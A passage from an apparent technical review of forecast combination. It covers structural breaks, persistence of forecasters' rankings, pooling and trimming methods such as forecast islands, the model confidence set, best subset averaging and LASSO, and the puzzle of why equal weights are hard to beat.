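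For example, a shop's weekly sales might vary randomly around 100, with a variance of 4. Model A always forecasts 100, so its error variance is also 4. Model B forecasts last week's sales, so last week's random variation adds to its error and raises its error variance to 8. That variation doesn't help predict this week's sales, so A encompasses B, and averaging the two forecasts gives an error variance of 5. The classical advice would be to drop B.

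Then average sales jump to 105. The shop doesn't refit model A until four more weeks have passed. The table gives the expected squared errors over 40 weeks.

| Period | A | B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 ordinary weeks | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| The week of the jump | 29 | 33 | 30 |
| The next 4 weeks | 29 | 8 | 11.25 |
| All 40 weeks | 7.1 | 8.6 | 6.25 |

Both models fail in the week of the jump, and averaging can't help. In the next four weeks B is by far the best. Over the whole period the average beats both models, although A encompassed B in every ordinary week and no test on data from those weeks would have justified keeping B.

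The result depends on how quickly the shop notices. If it had refitted A after two weeks instead of four, A alone would have scored 5.88 and the average 5.94, so dropping B would have been slightly better. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that forecasters should keep every encompassed model, and Hendry and Clements claim only that nobody can prove that encompassed forecasts should always be dropped. They think this matters in macroeconomics because "breaks seem pandemic" there.

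Simulations by Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann partly support this explanation. They generated artificial data from models fitted to American economic series, with and without sudden changes (breaks) in the models' parameters. Models without breaks could not reproduce how well combinations perform on real data. Adding breaks brought the results only modestly closer, so breaks are probably one of several reasons to combine forecasts.

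### Do the rankings last?

A shift can also reverse a ranking. In one simulation by Hendry and Clements, the model that was better before a pair of shifts had a mean squared error of 2.05 afterwards, against 1.63 for the other model and 0.65 for their plain average. A model may have a good record only because the kind of change that would harm its forecasts has not happened yet. A forecaster who gives that model extra weight, or drops the others, will do worse than the average when that change comes.

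In *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) tested whether models that had forecast well or badly in the past continued to do so. They applied linear and non-linear time-series models to a large set of economic variables from the G7 countries and compared the models' past rankings with their later performance. If rankings were pure luck, about a quarter of the models in the top quarter would be there again in the next period. Aiolfi and Timmermann found strong evidence of persistence among both the best and the worst models.

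Persistence among the worst forecasts is the more useful finding for deciding what to drop. Dropping the worst few only requires that bad models stay bad, whereas selecting a single forecast requires that the best one stay best. The earlier arithmetic gives a reason to expect bad models to stay bad, since very bad models can be told apart from the rest despite the noise.

Aiolfi and Timmermann used this persistence in a method with four steps. Suppose there are 40 models.

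1. Sort the models into groups by past performance. With quartiles, each of four groups has ten models.
2. Average the forecasts within each group with equal weights, which leaves four forecasts.
3. Estimate weights for these four forecasts by regressing past outcomes on them.
4. Pull the estimated weights part of the way towards equality.

If the regression gives the groups weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, moving each weight halfway to 0.25 gives 0.425, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.075. Each model in the best group then has a weight of 0.0425, and each in the worst group 0.0075. The weak models have little influence but remain in the combination, so they could regain weight if their performance improved.

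Kourentzes and colleagues contrast this with keeping only the top quarter of forecasts. Aiolfi and Timmermann wanted to estimate fewer weights, four instead of 40 in this example, because estimated weights contain errors. Their method doesn't reduce the number of models to run. They considered several ways of combining forecasts within and across the groups, and using only the best group's average amounts to ordinary pooling.

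Quartiles always produce groups of equal size, even where there is no natural division. If eight models have past mean squared errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.2, quartiles put the two models that scored 1.1 in different groups, and likewise the two that scored 1.2. Aiolfi and Timmermann also tried k-means clustering, which chooses groups so that the members of each are as close as possible to their group's average. With two groups, it puts the first six models in one and the last two in the other, as most people would by eye.

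Their combinations performed well out of sample, although they acknowledge that the schemes involve several subjective choices. The methods average forecasts, estimate weights and pull those weights towards equality, so the overall result alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from persistent rankings.

The evidence from financial forecasts is less encouraging. In *Relative performance persistence of financial forecasting models and its economic implications*, Poddig, Baitinger and Fieberg applied Aiolfi and Timmermann's measure of persistence to models that forecast investment returns. They found persistence in most parts of the ranking but none at the top, and many reversals in which the worst models of one period became the best of the next. When they simulated an investor who chose models by past performance, the investor did best on average with models from the middle of the ranking.

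These findings weaken the case for selection, but they also complicate dropping the worst. The reversals may occur because some models make bold forecasts. A model that predicts very high returns will rank near the top in a boom and near the bottom in a crash, so its rank depends more on the market than on its quality. Models in the middle tend to make cautious forecasts, which are seldom far wrong. If this is right, an average would get much of the same benefit, because the bold forecasts would offset each other.

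The two studies needn't conflict. A ranking lasts longer when the models' true differences in accuracy are large compared with the differences due to luck. With 30 past errors per model and a correlation of 0.8 between models' errors, luck alone spreads their past mean squared errors by about 15 per cent. If their true accuracy has a spread of 30 per cent, scores from two successive periods will have a correlation of about 0.8. If the true spread is only 5 per cent, the correlation will be about 0.1 and the ranking will be nearly useless. Investment returns are hard to forecast, so good models can be only slightly more accurate than poor ones. Accuracy can differ more for economic series like output and inflation. Whether skill lasts among human forecasters is a separate question.

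### Weak on average, useful at times

Both studies test whether past rank predicts future rank. Other information might also predict when a model's relative performance will change. Suppose one model's squared error is 1 point lower than another's in the 80 per cent of months when the economy is growing, and 4 points higher in the 20 per cent when it is in recession. The two are equally accurate on average, and a forecaster might reasonably drop either. Someone who could recognise a recession in time and switch models would reduce the average monthly squared error by 0.8 points compared with using only one of them.

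Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, looked for patterns like this in monthly forecasts of American industrial production and inflation from 1970 to 2016. They compared a benchmark that used only past values of the series being forecast with 117 models that each added one economic variable, such as housing starts. Over the whole period, only a handful of the models differed significantly from the benchmark in average accuracy, and most of those were less accurate. For inflation a year ahead, only one of the 117 was significantly more accurate than the benchmark.

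These averages would justify dropping almost all of the richer models, but Granziera and Sekhposyan found that relative performance was generally predictable from information available at the time. The richer models mostly did better in turbulent periods, such as recessions and times of financial stress. Past relative performance was also a good predictor. Correcting for the false positives expected from so many tests removed many of the significant results, but far more remained than in the comparison of averages.

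They then tried to use this pattern to improve forecasts. At each date, one rule regressed past differences in squared error between a richer model and the benchmark on an indicator such as financial conditions. The rule used the richer model if the regression predicted that this model would have the smaller squared error, and the benchmark otherwise. Another rule averaged the two forecasts, giving the richer model a weight equal to its estimated probability of having the smaller error. In many cases these rules produced sizeable gains, especially for forecasts more than one month ahead and when the indicator was financial conditions or past relative performance.

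The test was easier than real forecasting, because Granziera and Sekhposyan used revised economic data that forecasters did not have at the time. Official recession dates are also published late, so they tried substitutes that a forecaster could have known sooner, such as whether unemployment was above 6 per cent.

Later work has developed this approach. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating forecast performance with state dependence*, propose a method that allows relative accuracy to change when an economic variable crosses a threshold, which the forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand. Zhu and Timmermann, in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, show that whether switching between forecasts helps depends on how strongly the chosen indicator is related to the forecasts' relative accuracy, and on how accurate the predictors used by the underlying models are.

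When pooling forecasts, leaving one out this month is different from abandoning it. A model that predicts badly in normal times can stay in the candidate set with zero weight and return when conditions change. This works only if someone keeps running it and recording its errors, so leaving it out for a month saves no work.

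## How do pooling methods decide which forecasts to keep?

To form a pool, a forecaster needs a way to compare the candidate forecasts and a rule for how many to keep. Some methods score each forecast separately and keep those ranked above a cutoff. Others score whole pools, so whether a forecast is kept depends on the others in the pool.

### Keeping a fixed share

The easiest rule is to rank the forecasts by a criterion and keep the best 25 or 50 per cent, which gives a top-quantile pool. With 20 models, the top quarter is a pool of five.

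The method needs one number per forecast. This can be an AIC, an error in a validation period or a weaker measure such as adjusted R², which is the proportion of the variation in past data that a model explains, reduced for each extra parameter. The user chooses the measure and the share of forecasts to keep. As Kourentzes and colleagues point out, no statistic guides the choice of share, so the cut-off is arbitrary.

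Only the order of the scores matters, not the gaps between them. In the earlier example of eight models, six had similar errors and two were far worse. Keeping the top 75 per cent happens to select exactly the six good models, but with seven good models, it would have dropped one.

The method also drops the same number of forecasts whether the ranking rests on five past errors or 500, and it ignores error correlation.

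### Stopping at the first large gap

Kourentzes and colleagues propose a method called forecast islands, in which the scores themselves determine the cut-off. The forecaster goes down the ranking and stops when the scores suddenly get much worse. The name refers to the small groups of forecasts, separated by gaps, that appear on a plot of the sorted scores. The steps are:

1. Make sure that a lower score is better. Adjusted R², for example, needs multiplying by −1.
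2. Sort the forecasts from best to worst.
3. Subtract from each score the one before it. The best forecast has none before it, so its difference is zero.
4. Go down the list. At each forecast, take all the differences so far, including the new one, and find their lower quartile Q1 and upper quartile Q3. The threshold is Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).
5. Stop at the first difference that reaches the threshold, and keep the forecasts before it.

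The threshold is the usual rule for marking outliers on a box plot. It is applied to the differences between the sorted scores, which have no upward trend, because it would make little sense for the scores themselves, which can only rise.

Suppose eight models have the following root mean squared errors (the square root of the mean squared error) in a validation period.

| Model | Error | Difference | Threshold | Decision |
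|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | – | Keep |
| 2 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Keep |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0.48 | Keep |
| 4 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Keep |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Keep |
| 6 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | Keep |
| 7 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | Stop |
| 8 | 14.2 | – | – | Drop |

At model 4, for example, the differences so far are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their quartiles are 0.15 and 0.35, so the threshold is 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.65. The jump to model 7 is far above its threshold, so the pool consists of the first six models.

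Because the threshold moves, the result can depend on the order of the gaps. If model 4 had done slightly better and scored 10.7, the gap of 0.5 would come between models 4 and 5, where the threshold is 0.45. The pool would then shrink to four models, losing two whose scores had not changed.

The scale of the criterion can also affect which forecasts are kept. Switching from root mean squared error to mean squared error can't change a ranking, so it never affects a top-quantile pool. But it stretches the gaps between the larger errors, which can change a pool that depends on those gaps. If the first five models scored 10.0, 10.3, 10.5, 10.7 and 11.14, the fifth would stay in the pool, but squaring all the scores would remove it.

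The rule also can't identify a large difference until there are a few differences to compare. If the forecaster calculates quartiles by the usual interpolation, neither the second nor the third difference can reach the threshold unless some scores are exactly tied. The pool therefore has at least three members, even if the best model is far ahead of the rest. A forecaster who wants to be able to select a single model has to allow for that separately.

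The user only has to choose the criterion, since 1.5 is a convention, but that choice can change the pool. Kourentzes and colleagues show this with 19 exponential smoothing models of one monthly series. AIC rose gradually across the models, while adjusted R² worsened in several steep steps, and the two criteria gave different pools.

The forecast islands method works for sales managers' judgments as well as for model forecasts, provided all the forecasts have comparable scores. Like the top-quantile method, it doesn't account for correlation between the forecasts' errors.

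### Dropping a model only when a test rejects it

Both of these methods treat a difference in scores as a real difference in accuracy, although it may be due to luck. The model confidence set, a procedure by Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), drops a model only if it is significantly less accurate than others in a statistical test.

Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used it for nowcasts of Singapore's economic growth. A nowcast is an estimate for the current quarter, made before the official figure is available. Attolico fitted penalised regressions, random forests, neural networks and other models to about 70 economic and social variables, then chose which models to combine as follows:

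1. Record each model's squared error in each quarter.
2. For every pair of models, take the difference between their squared errors in each quarter.
3. Test whether all the models could be equally accurate. The test statistic can be the largest gap between any two models, measured in standard errors.
4. If the test rejects equal accuracy at the 10 per cent level, drop the worst model and return to step 3 with the rest.
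5. Stop when the test no longer rejects.

The test requires an estimate of how large the biggest gap would be by chance. Attolico used a block bootstrap, which draws random blocks of four consecutive quarters from the record and joins them into an artificial record of the same length. Using four-quarter blocks preserves any pattern within a year. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the gaps vary by chance alone. Attolico then combined the surviving models using a plain average and two kinds of weighted average.

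Suppose three models have mean squared errors of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6, and the largest gap is 3 standard errors. If equally accurate models would show a gap of 2.1 standard errors or more only 10 per cent of the time, the test rejects equal accuracy and the method drops the third model. The remaining two are perhaps one standard error apart, which is too little to reject equal accuracy, so the method keeps both.

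The test compares all the models jointly because testing each pair separately would produce too many false differences. Ten equally good models make 45 pairs, so separate tests at the 10 per cent level would produce four or five false differences on average.

The user must supply each model's past errors for the same dates and choose a measure of loss, a significance level and a block length. Raising the significance level from 10 to 25 per cent would drop more models.

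The size of the pool depends on the amount of evidence. With a short or noisy record, the test may reject no models, so the forecaster averages all the forecasts. With a long record, even small differences become statistically significant, and the pool may shrink to one or two models. This is consistent with the earlier finding that very bad forecasts are easy to detect while slightly weak ones are not. But a poor model may stay in the pool because there are too few past errors to show that it is poor.

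Correlation between models' errors affects the test only indirectly, by making two models easier to compare. Making different errors from the others does not help a model stay in, so the test will keep two near copies and drop a significantly weaker model that would have improved the average.

### Trying every pool

A forecaster can avoid this problem by scoring the combined forecast instead of its members. Suppose three unbiased forecasts, A, B and C, have error variances of 1, 1.1 and 1.5. A and B are near copies, with an error correlation of 0.95, while C's errors have a correlation of 0.08 with A's and 0.23 with B's. The table gives the squared error of each possible average.

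| Pool | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1.025 |
| A and C | 0.675 |
| B and C | 0.800 |
| A, B and C | 0.711 |

Pooling the two most accurate forecasts, A and B, gives slightly worse results than using A alone. The best pool leaves out B, the second most accurate forecast, and includes the least accurate one.

One method, which Elliott (2011) calls best subset averaging in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, is to average the forecasts in every subset of two or more, calculate what each average's squared error would have been in the past, and use the subset with the smallest error. The forecaster can calculate all these errors from one estimate of the variances and covariances of the individual forecasts' errors.

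Elliott cites an earlier search over subsets by Swanson and Zheng (2001), who fitted a regression to every subset and chose among them with an information criterion. Elliott instead gives every forecast in a subset the same weight, so past data are used only to choose which forecasts to include. Elliott chose this form because theory suggested that it covers the cases in which the complete average does worst. If forecasts are about equally accurate and their errors are not negatively correlated, the complete average tends to lose most when the best weights are equal for a few forecasts and zero for the others.

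The user needs a record of past errors and has few settings to choose. The method picks the subset with the lowest past error, however small its lead. The user can instead require a subset to beat the complete average by a chosen percentage before replacing it. In the example, the average of A and C beats the complete average by 5 per cent, so a margin of 10 per cent would keep all three forecasts. Elliott leaves out subsets of one, so the method never selects a single forecast.

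The difficulty is the number of subsets. Four forecasts have 11 subsets with at least two members (six of two, four of three and one of four). In general, n forecasts have 2ⁿ − n − 1 such subsets, so each additional forecast roughly doubles the work.

| Candidate forecasts | All subsets of two or more | Subsets of two to six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 837 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 60,439 |
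| 30 | 1,073,741,793 | 768,181 |

Limiting the size of the pool makes the search much shorter. In *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, Diebold and Shin (2018) considered pools of one to six forecasters from a group of 23, which left 145,498 averages to compare in each period.

When even this is too many, the forecaster can draw subsets at random. A sample of 5,000 from a billion subsets will almost certainly miss the very best one, but it has a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one from the best 0.1 per cent.

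If a forecaster draws subsets at random from 30 forecasts, with every subset equally likely, about 96 per cent of the draws will have between 10 and 20 members, and only about one in 6,000 will have five or fewer. A forecaster who thinks a small pool may be best should therefore draw the size first and then the members.

### Removing one forecast at a time

Another way to shorten the search is to start with all the candidates and repeatedly remove the forecast whose absence helps most. Wang, Kang and Li (2022) do this in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, with a method that considers robustness, accuracy and diversity together. They call a forecast robust if the size of its errors varies little from one date to another.

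Their criterion for a pool of M forecasts is:

average mean squared error of the forecasts − κ × (sum over all pairs of the mean squared difference between the two forecasts) / M²

The first term measures accuracy and the second measures diversity. If κ is 0, only accuracy counts. If κ is 1, the second term equals the variance of the forecasts around their mean. For forecasts of 104 and 112, the squared difference is 64, and dividing it by 4 gives a variance of 16. By the identity in the first section, the criterion with κ at 1 equals the mean squared error of the pool's plain average.

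Wang, Kang and Li measure diversity by squared differences because these add up across pairs to give the diversity of the whole pool. An average of pairwise correlations would not describe the pool's diversity, since correlations do not add up in this way.

The method works as follows:

1. Fit the models and have each one forecast a validation period as long as the period that the final forecasts will cover.
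2. For each forecast, calculate the variance of its absolute errors over the validation period. Drop any forecast whose variance is above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where the quartiles now come from the variances of all the forecasts.
3. Calculate the criterion for the remaining forecasts, with κ set to 1.
4. Work out what the criterion would be after removing each forecast in turn.
5. Remove the forecast whose absence gives the lowest value, provided that this reduces the criterion by at least 5 per cent.
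6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no removal achieves this or only two forecasts are left.

In the three-forecast example, removing B lowers the squared error from 0.711 to 0.675. This 5.1 per cent reduction is just enough to justify removing B. Removing A or C would have raised the error.

Step 2 removes forecasts that are usually good but occasionally very bad. It measures only how much the errors vary in size, so a forecast that is always too high by 50 has a variance of zero and passes, though later steps may remove it for inaccuracy. The check can also use very little data. Wang, Kang and Li use six years of validation data for yearly series, so each variance comes from six errors.

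The user sets κ, the minimum reduction and the length of the validation period. Wang, Kang and Li suggest a minimum reduction of 5 per cent. They also describe an automatic version that tries values of κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the value whose pool has the most accurate plain average in the validation period.

With 30 candidates, this search compares at most 462 removals, whereas an exhaustive search would compare about a billion subsets. But it never reconsiders a forecast it has removed, and it can stop too early. Suppose 15 of the 30 forecasts have an error variance of 1, the other 15 have a variance of 2, and all the correlations are 0.8. Dropping all 15 weaker forecasts would reduce the squared error of the average by 31 per cent, but dropping the first reduces it by only about 1 per cent. That fails the 5 per cent rule, so the search stops immediately and keeps all 30.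 The rule is easier to satisfy with fewer candidates, and Wang, Kang and Li's main tests used 6 or 15 models.

Earlier methods also considered diversity, but not together with accuracy and robustness. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), for instance, screened forecasts separately for accuracy and for correlated errors.

### Letting a regression set weights to zero

Diebold and Shin start by weighting the forecasts instead of choosing subsets of them. An ordinary regression seldom sets any weight to exactly zero, and it has no unique solution when there are more forecasters than dates. Diebold and Shin had 23 forecasters and used at most 20 quarters of data at a time.

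Their first step is a LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It chooses the weights βᵢ that minimise:

sum over past dates of (outcome − weighted sum of the forecasts)² + λ × sum of |βᵢ|

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Giving a little weight to a forecast that has none raises the penalty by λ per unit, so its weight stays at exactly zero unless the squared error would fall by more than that. If the squared error would fall by 3 per unit of weight, the forecast gets some weight when λ is 2 but none when λ is 4. A near copy of a forecast that already has weight can do little to reduce the squared error further, so the LASSO tends to leave it out.

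The penalty also pulls the remaining weights towards zero, which can make the combined forecast too close to zero. If two forecasters remain with weights of 0.4 each, and both predict growth of 2 per cent, the combined forecast is only 1.6 per cent.

The second step corrects this. The forecaster discards everyone with a weight of zero and estimates new weights for the k survivors, this time with a penalty on their distance from equality:

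λ₂ × sum of (βᵢ − 1/k)²

If the method keeps five forecasts, a light penalty leaves the regression weights almost unchanged and a very heavy one makes each weight 0.2. A variant penalises the absolute distance from 1/k, where k is the number of forecasts kept, instead of the squared distance, so that some weights can be exactly 1/k. The forecaster can also skip estimating the weights and take a simple average of the forecasts kept.

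Diebold and Shin would have preferred to apply both penalties in a single step, but the equal weight 1/k jumps whenever a forecaster enters or leaves the pool, which makes the best weights hard to find.

The method needs a complete table of past forecasts and outcomes. Professional forecasters often skip surveys, so Diebold and Shin kept the 23 who replied most often and filled the remaining gaps with estimates. The user also has to choose the two penalties and how much past data to use. Diebold and Shin first tried 200 penalty strengths and picked the best with hindsight, which nobody can do when making a real forecast. They then devised simpler rules that replace the penalties with a fixed or maximum pool size. One rule averages the forecasters with the best individual records over the past 20 quarters. Another searches directly for the best average, like Elliott's method with a limit on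 pool size.

These two rules can select different forecasters, because the second is based on what each forecaster adds to the average. Diebold and Shin compare this to choosing shares for a portfolio.

The LASSO is less reliable when forecasts are highly correlated. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, explain that its success depends on sparsity, which means that only a few of the forecasts are relevant. To pick those few consistently, it also needs the irrelevant forecasts to be hard to reproduce from the relevant ones. Forecasts of the same quantity, made from similar data, often fail both conditions.

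Lee and Lee subtract the average of all the forecasts from each forecast before running the regression, which removes much of what the forecasts share. If three forecasts are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5, their average is 2.1 and the differences are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. The regression tests whether these differences help to predict the average's errors. The method adjusts the average and need not drop any forecast, because a forecast whose difference gets no weight can still influence the result through the average.

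### Two meanings of "trimming"

Wang, Kang and Li use "trimming" as another word for pooling. Trimming in this sense differs from a trimmed mean, a combination operator that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts on each occasion, whoever made them.

Suppose five managers forecast umbrella sales of 480, 500, 505, 520 and 610. The plain mean is 523. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest values is about 508. But if the manager who said 505 has by far the worst record, a pooling method may drop that forecast, even though it is the middle one, and keep the other four, whose mean is 527.5.

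A winsorized mean is a milder version of the trimmed mean. It replaces the extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones, so 480 becomes 500, 610 becomes 520, and the mean is 509. In their review of forecast combinations, Wang and colleagues group both with the median as less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the plain average.

A trimmed mean doesn't require past errors, so it works for forecasters with no track record. It also protects against a typing error or a broken model, even when the source has been reliable until now. However, it will drop the forecast of a manager who predicted 610 because a large order had just come in, and it will keep the forecasts of someone who is usually wrong but seldom extreme. An analyst can use both approaches by choosing a pool from past records and then taking the trimmed mean of its forecasts.

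### The procedures side by side

The table covers only the methods that form a pool from past performance.

| Procedure | Criterion | Cut-off rule | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quantile | Any score for each forecast | Keep a share chosen by the user | Ignored |
| Forecast islands | Any score for each forecast | Stop at the first difference of at least Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) | Ignored |
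| Model confidence set | Past losses, such as squared errors | Stop when a joint test no longer rejects equal accuracy | Affects how easily the test detects a gap; no credit for diversity |
| Best subset averaging | Past squared error of each subset's average | Keep the subset with the lowest error | Included in the score |
| Robustness, accuracy and diversity | Variance of absolute errors, then squared error of the pool's average | Stop when no removal reduces the error by 5 per cent | Included through differences between forecasts |
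| Two-step LASSO | Past squared error plus a penalty on weights | Drop forecasts with zero weight | Included through the regression, but high correlation makes the choice less reliable |

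## Why are equal weights hard to beat?

A forecaster who knew how accurate each forecast was and how their errors were correlated could calculate the weights with the lowest expected squared error. By that measure, those weights could never do worse than equal weights. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights, and a plain average often does as well as the estimated weights or better. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

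Elliott found the pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls economic forecasters in the United States every quarter. Elliott formed all 9,015 possible groups of three who had forecast real output for at least 15 of the same quarters since 1980. Elliott then estimated weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the last third. The plain average beat the estimated weights in more than half of the groups. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, required more than 40 shared quarters and found that the average won in about half of 6,648 groups. Longer records may have helped the estimated weights, though the two studies also cover different years.

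### The best weights in theory

The optimal weights for unbiased forecasts are:

w* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances and covariances of the forecasts' errors. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and 1 is a column of ones. The numerator adds up each row of the inverse, and dividing by the total of these sums makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and an error correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.612. The rows of the inverse covariance matrix sum to 0.789 and 0.345, for a total of 1.134. Dividing each sum by the total gives weights of 0.70 and 0.30. The error variance of the combined forecast is 1 divided by the total, or 0.882.

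| Weights | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (the better forecast alone) | 1.000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (equal) | 0.931 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (proportional to 1/variance) | 0.894 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 (optimal) | 0.882 |

Equal weights give an error variance 5.6 per cent above the minimum, so a forecaster can get most of the benefit of combining without knowing anything about the two forecasts.

Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that regression weights are equivalent to these if the forecaster constrains them to sum to one.

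Elliott explains that equal weights are exactly optimal when every row of the covariance matrix has the same total. With two forecasts, this means equal variances, but with more, the correlations can also differ. For example, four equally accurate forecasters might form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 between the pairs. Every row still adds up to the same number, so no other weights improve on the average.

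### What it costs to estimate the weights

With two forecasts, using a weight other than the best one increases the combined forecast's error variance by the square of its distance from the best weight, times the variance of the difference between the two errors. In the example, that variance is 1.275 and the best weight is 0.696. Equal weights are 0.196 away from the best weight, so they add 0.196² × 1.275 = 0.049.

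An estimated weight also misses, by a different amount in each sample. With T past errors, its standard error is about:

√[0.882/(1.275 × T)]

This is 0.196 with 18 past errors (T = 18), so an estimated weight is typically as far from the best weight as 0.5 is, and the two methods are equally accurate on average. Estimated weights do better with a longer record and worse with a shorter one.

The relative loss in accuracy is about 1/T for each weight that the forecaster has to estimate. If n weights sum to one, only n − 1 have to be estimated, so the total loss is about (n − 1)/T. With ten forecasts and the same gain of 5.6 per cent, it would take about 160 past errors, or 40 years of quarterly forecasts, for the gain to offset the loss.

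In 2009, Smith and Wallis proposed that equal weights are hard to beat because other weights have to be estimated, which adds error. They thought this error was not large, but that the gains from better weights were often smaller.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues support this with a simulation in *The forecast combination puzzle*. They generated artificial series in which each value depended on the previous two, and combined one forecast based on the latest value with another based on the value before it. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and kept everything else at its true value, so any loss came from estimating the weights. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, estimating the optimal weights raised the error variance by 3 to 4 per cent compared with equal weights, in line with the rule of thumb's prediction of 1/30, or 3.3 per cent. When one forecast was much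 better, estimating the weights lowered the error variance by up to 16 per cent.

Claeskens and colleagues also point out that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast even if every individual forecast is unbiased. If the first of two forecasts tends to get extra weight when it is higher than the second, the combined forecast will be too high on average. The bias equals the covariance between the first forecast's estimated weight and the gap between the two forecasts. But in their simulation the squared bias was negligible in every case. The harm came from the extra variance, so their explanation is in practice a more careful version of Smith and Wallis's.

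Smith and Wallis concluded that anyone who estimates weights should usually ignore the covariances and make each weight inversely proportional to mean squared error. The simulation supports this, since these simpler weights lost little more than 1 per cent in accuracy when the forecasts were about equally accurate and achieved most of the gain when one was much better.

In the two-forecast example, the simpler method estimates a weight of 0.6 instead of the optimal 0.70, but with 18 past errors its standard error is only about half that of the estimated optimal weight. The combined forecast then has an expected error variance of about 0.906, against 0.931 with either equal weights or estimated optimal weights.

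This advice works less well for highly correlated forecasts. If the correlation in the example were 0.9, the best weights would be 1.35 and −0.35, and equal weights would have an error variance 22 per cent above the minimum. Weights calculated without the covariance would remove less than a quarter of that excess.

### How much is there to gain?

Regression works reliably on many other problems, so estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is also small. Elliott and Liao therefore ask how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the best weights.

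One explanation starts from two facts about the professional forecasters in the survey: most have similar error variances, and their errors are positively correlated. Only one of the 1,229 pairs that Elliott examined had a negative correlation. Errors are correlated because a surprise such as an oil shock affects everyone, and variances may be similar because forecasters who do very badly stop taking part.

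Elliott and Liao then drew random sets of correlations that fitted these facts, keeping only those with no negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of sets, the error was less than 5 per cent higher with equal weights than with optimal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past errors, estimating the weights adds 6 per cent to the error, which is more than the gain from optimal weights in nearly all the sets. With 200 past errors, it adds 3 per cent, which is still more than the gain in 90 per cent of the sets.

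Part of each forecast error is a shock that no forecaster could have foreseen. Better weights can't reduce this part, but it still makes the weights harder to estimate, so the case for equal weights is stronger when the outcome is less predictable.

The table gives the mean squared errors from some of their simulations. These use 100 past errors, and half of each forecast's error variance is unforeseeable. "Regression" estimates all the weights, "pulled" moves those weights towards equality, and "subset" is the best subset averaging described earlier.

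| Forecasts | Best possible | Equal | Regression | Pulled | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, random correlations | 1.404 | 1.427 | 1.495 | 1.426 | 1.464 |
| 7, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.464 | 1.465 |
| 8, of which 7 deserve weight | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.155 | 1.214 |
| 8, of which 2 deserve weight | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.702 | 1.530 |

Equal weights beat regression in the first and third rows, where they are already close to the best possible result, but lose in the other two, where there is more room for improvement. The estimation-error explanation predicts this pattern, which also shows that the puzzle doesn't hold in every case.

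The second row weakens the argument. When the optimal weights can be negative, regression beats equal weights with 100 past errors, and the optimal weights for highly correlated forecasts are often negative. Elliott justifies excluding negative weights partly by the good record of averaging, but that record is what the argument is supposed to explain. The claim that the gains are small is therefore well supported for forecasters who are about equally good and not too similar, but less so for near copies of unequal quality.

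Unlike in these simulations, the best weights for real forecasts may also change over time. A regression then estimates their average over the past, which may not suit the present. Using only recent data helps but leaves fewer forecast errors for estimating the weights.

### Do weak tests favour the average?

An alternative explanation is that equal weights are hard to beat because of how researchers compare forecasts. Forecasters usually fit each model first and then estimate the weights. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) find that, in large samples, nearly all the variation in a combined forecast's accuracy from one sample to another comes from fitting the models and almost none from estimating the weights.

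Accuracy hardly changes near the best weights, just as height hardly changes near the top of a hill, so a small error in the weights has very little effect. A small change in the models' own parameters can noticeably raise or lower the combination's accuracy, because forecasters choose them to make each model accurate by itself, and those values are seldom the best for the combination. With n observations, the effect of errors in the weights shrinks roughly like 1/n (0.01 at n = 100), and the effect of errors in the parameters shrinks roughly like 1/√n (0.1 at n = 100).

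This conflicts less with the findings of Claeskens and co-authors than Zischke and colleagues suggest. A loss of (n − 1)/T, where n is the number of forecasts, is also inversely proportional to the length of the record, T. It can be small compared with the variation due to the models and still exceed the gain from better weights. The plain average uses the same fitted models, so their faults affect both combinations. Poor fitting can hide a difference between two sets of weights, but it doesn't explain why equal weights would do better.

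Researchers normally assume that equal weights are no worse than other weights, and give up that assumption only if a statistical test rejects it. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) show that the usual test has low power, meaning that it often fails to detect a real difference.

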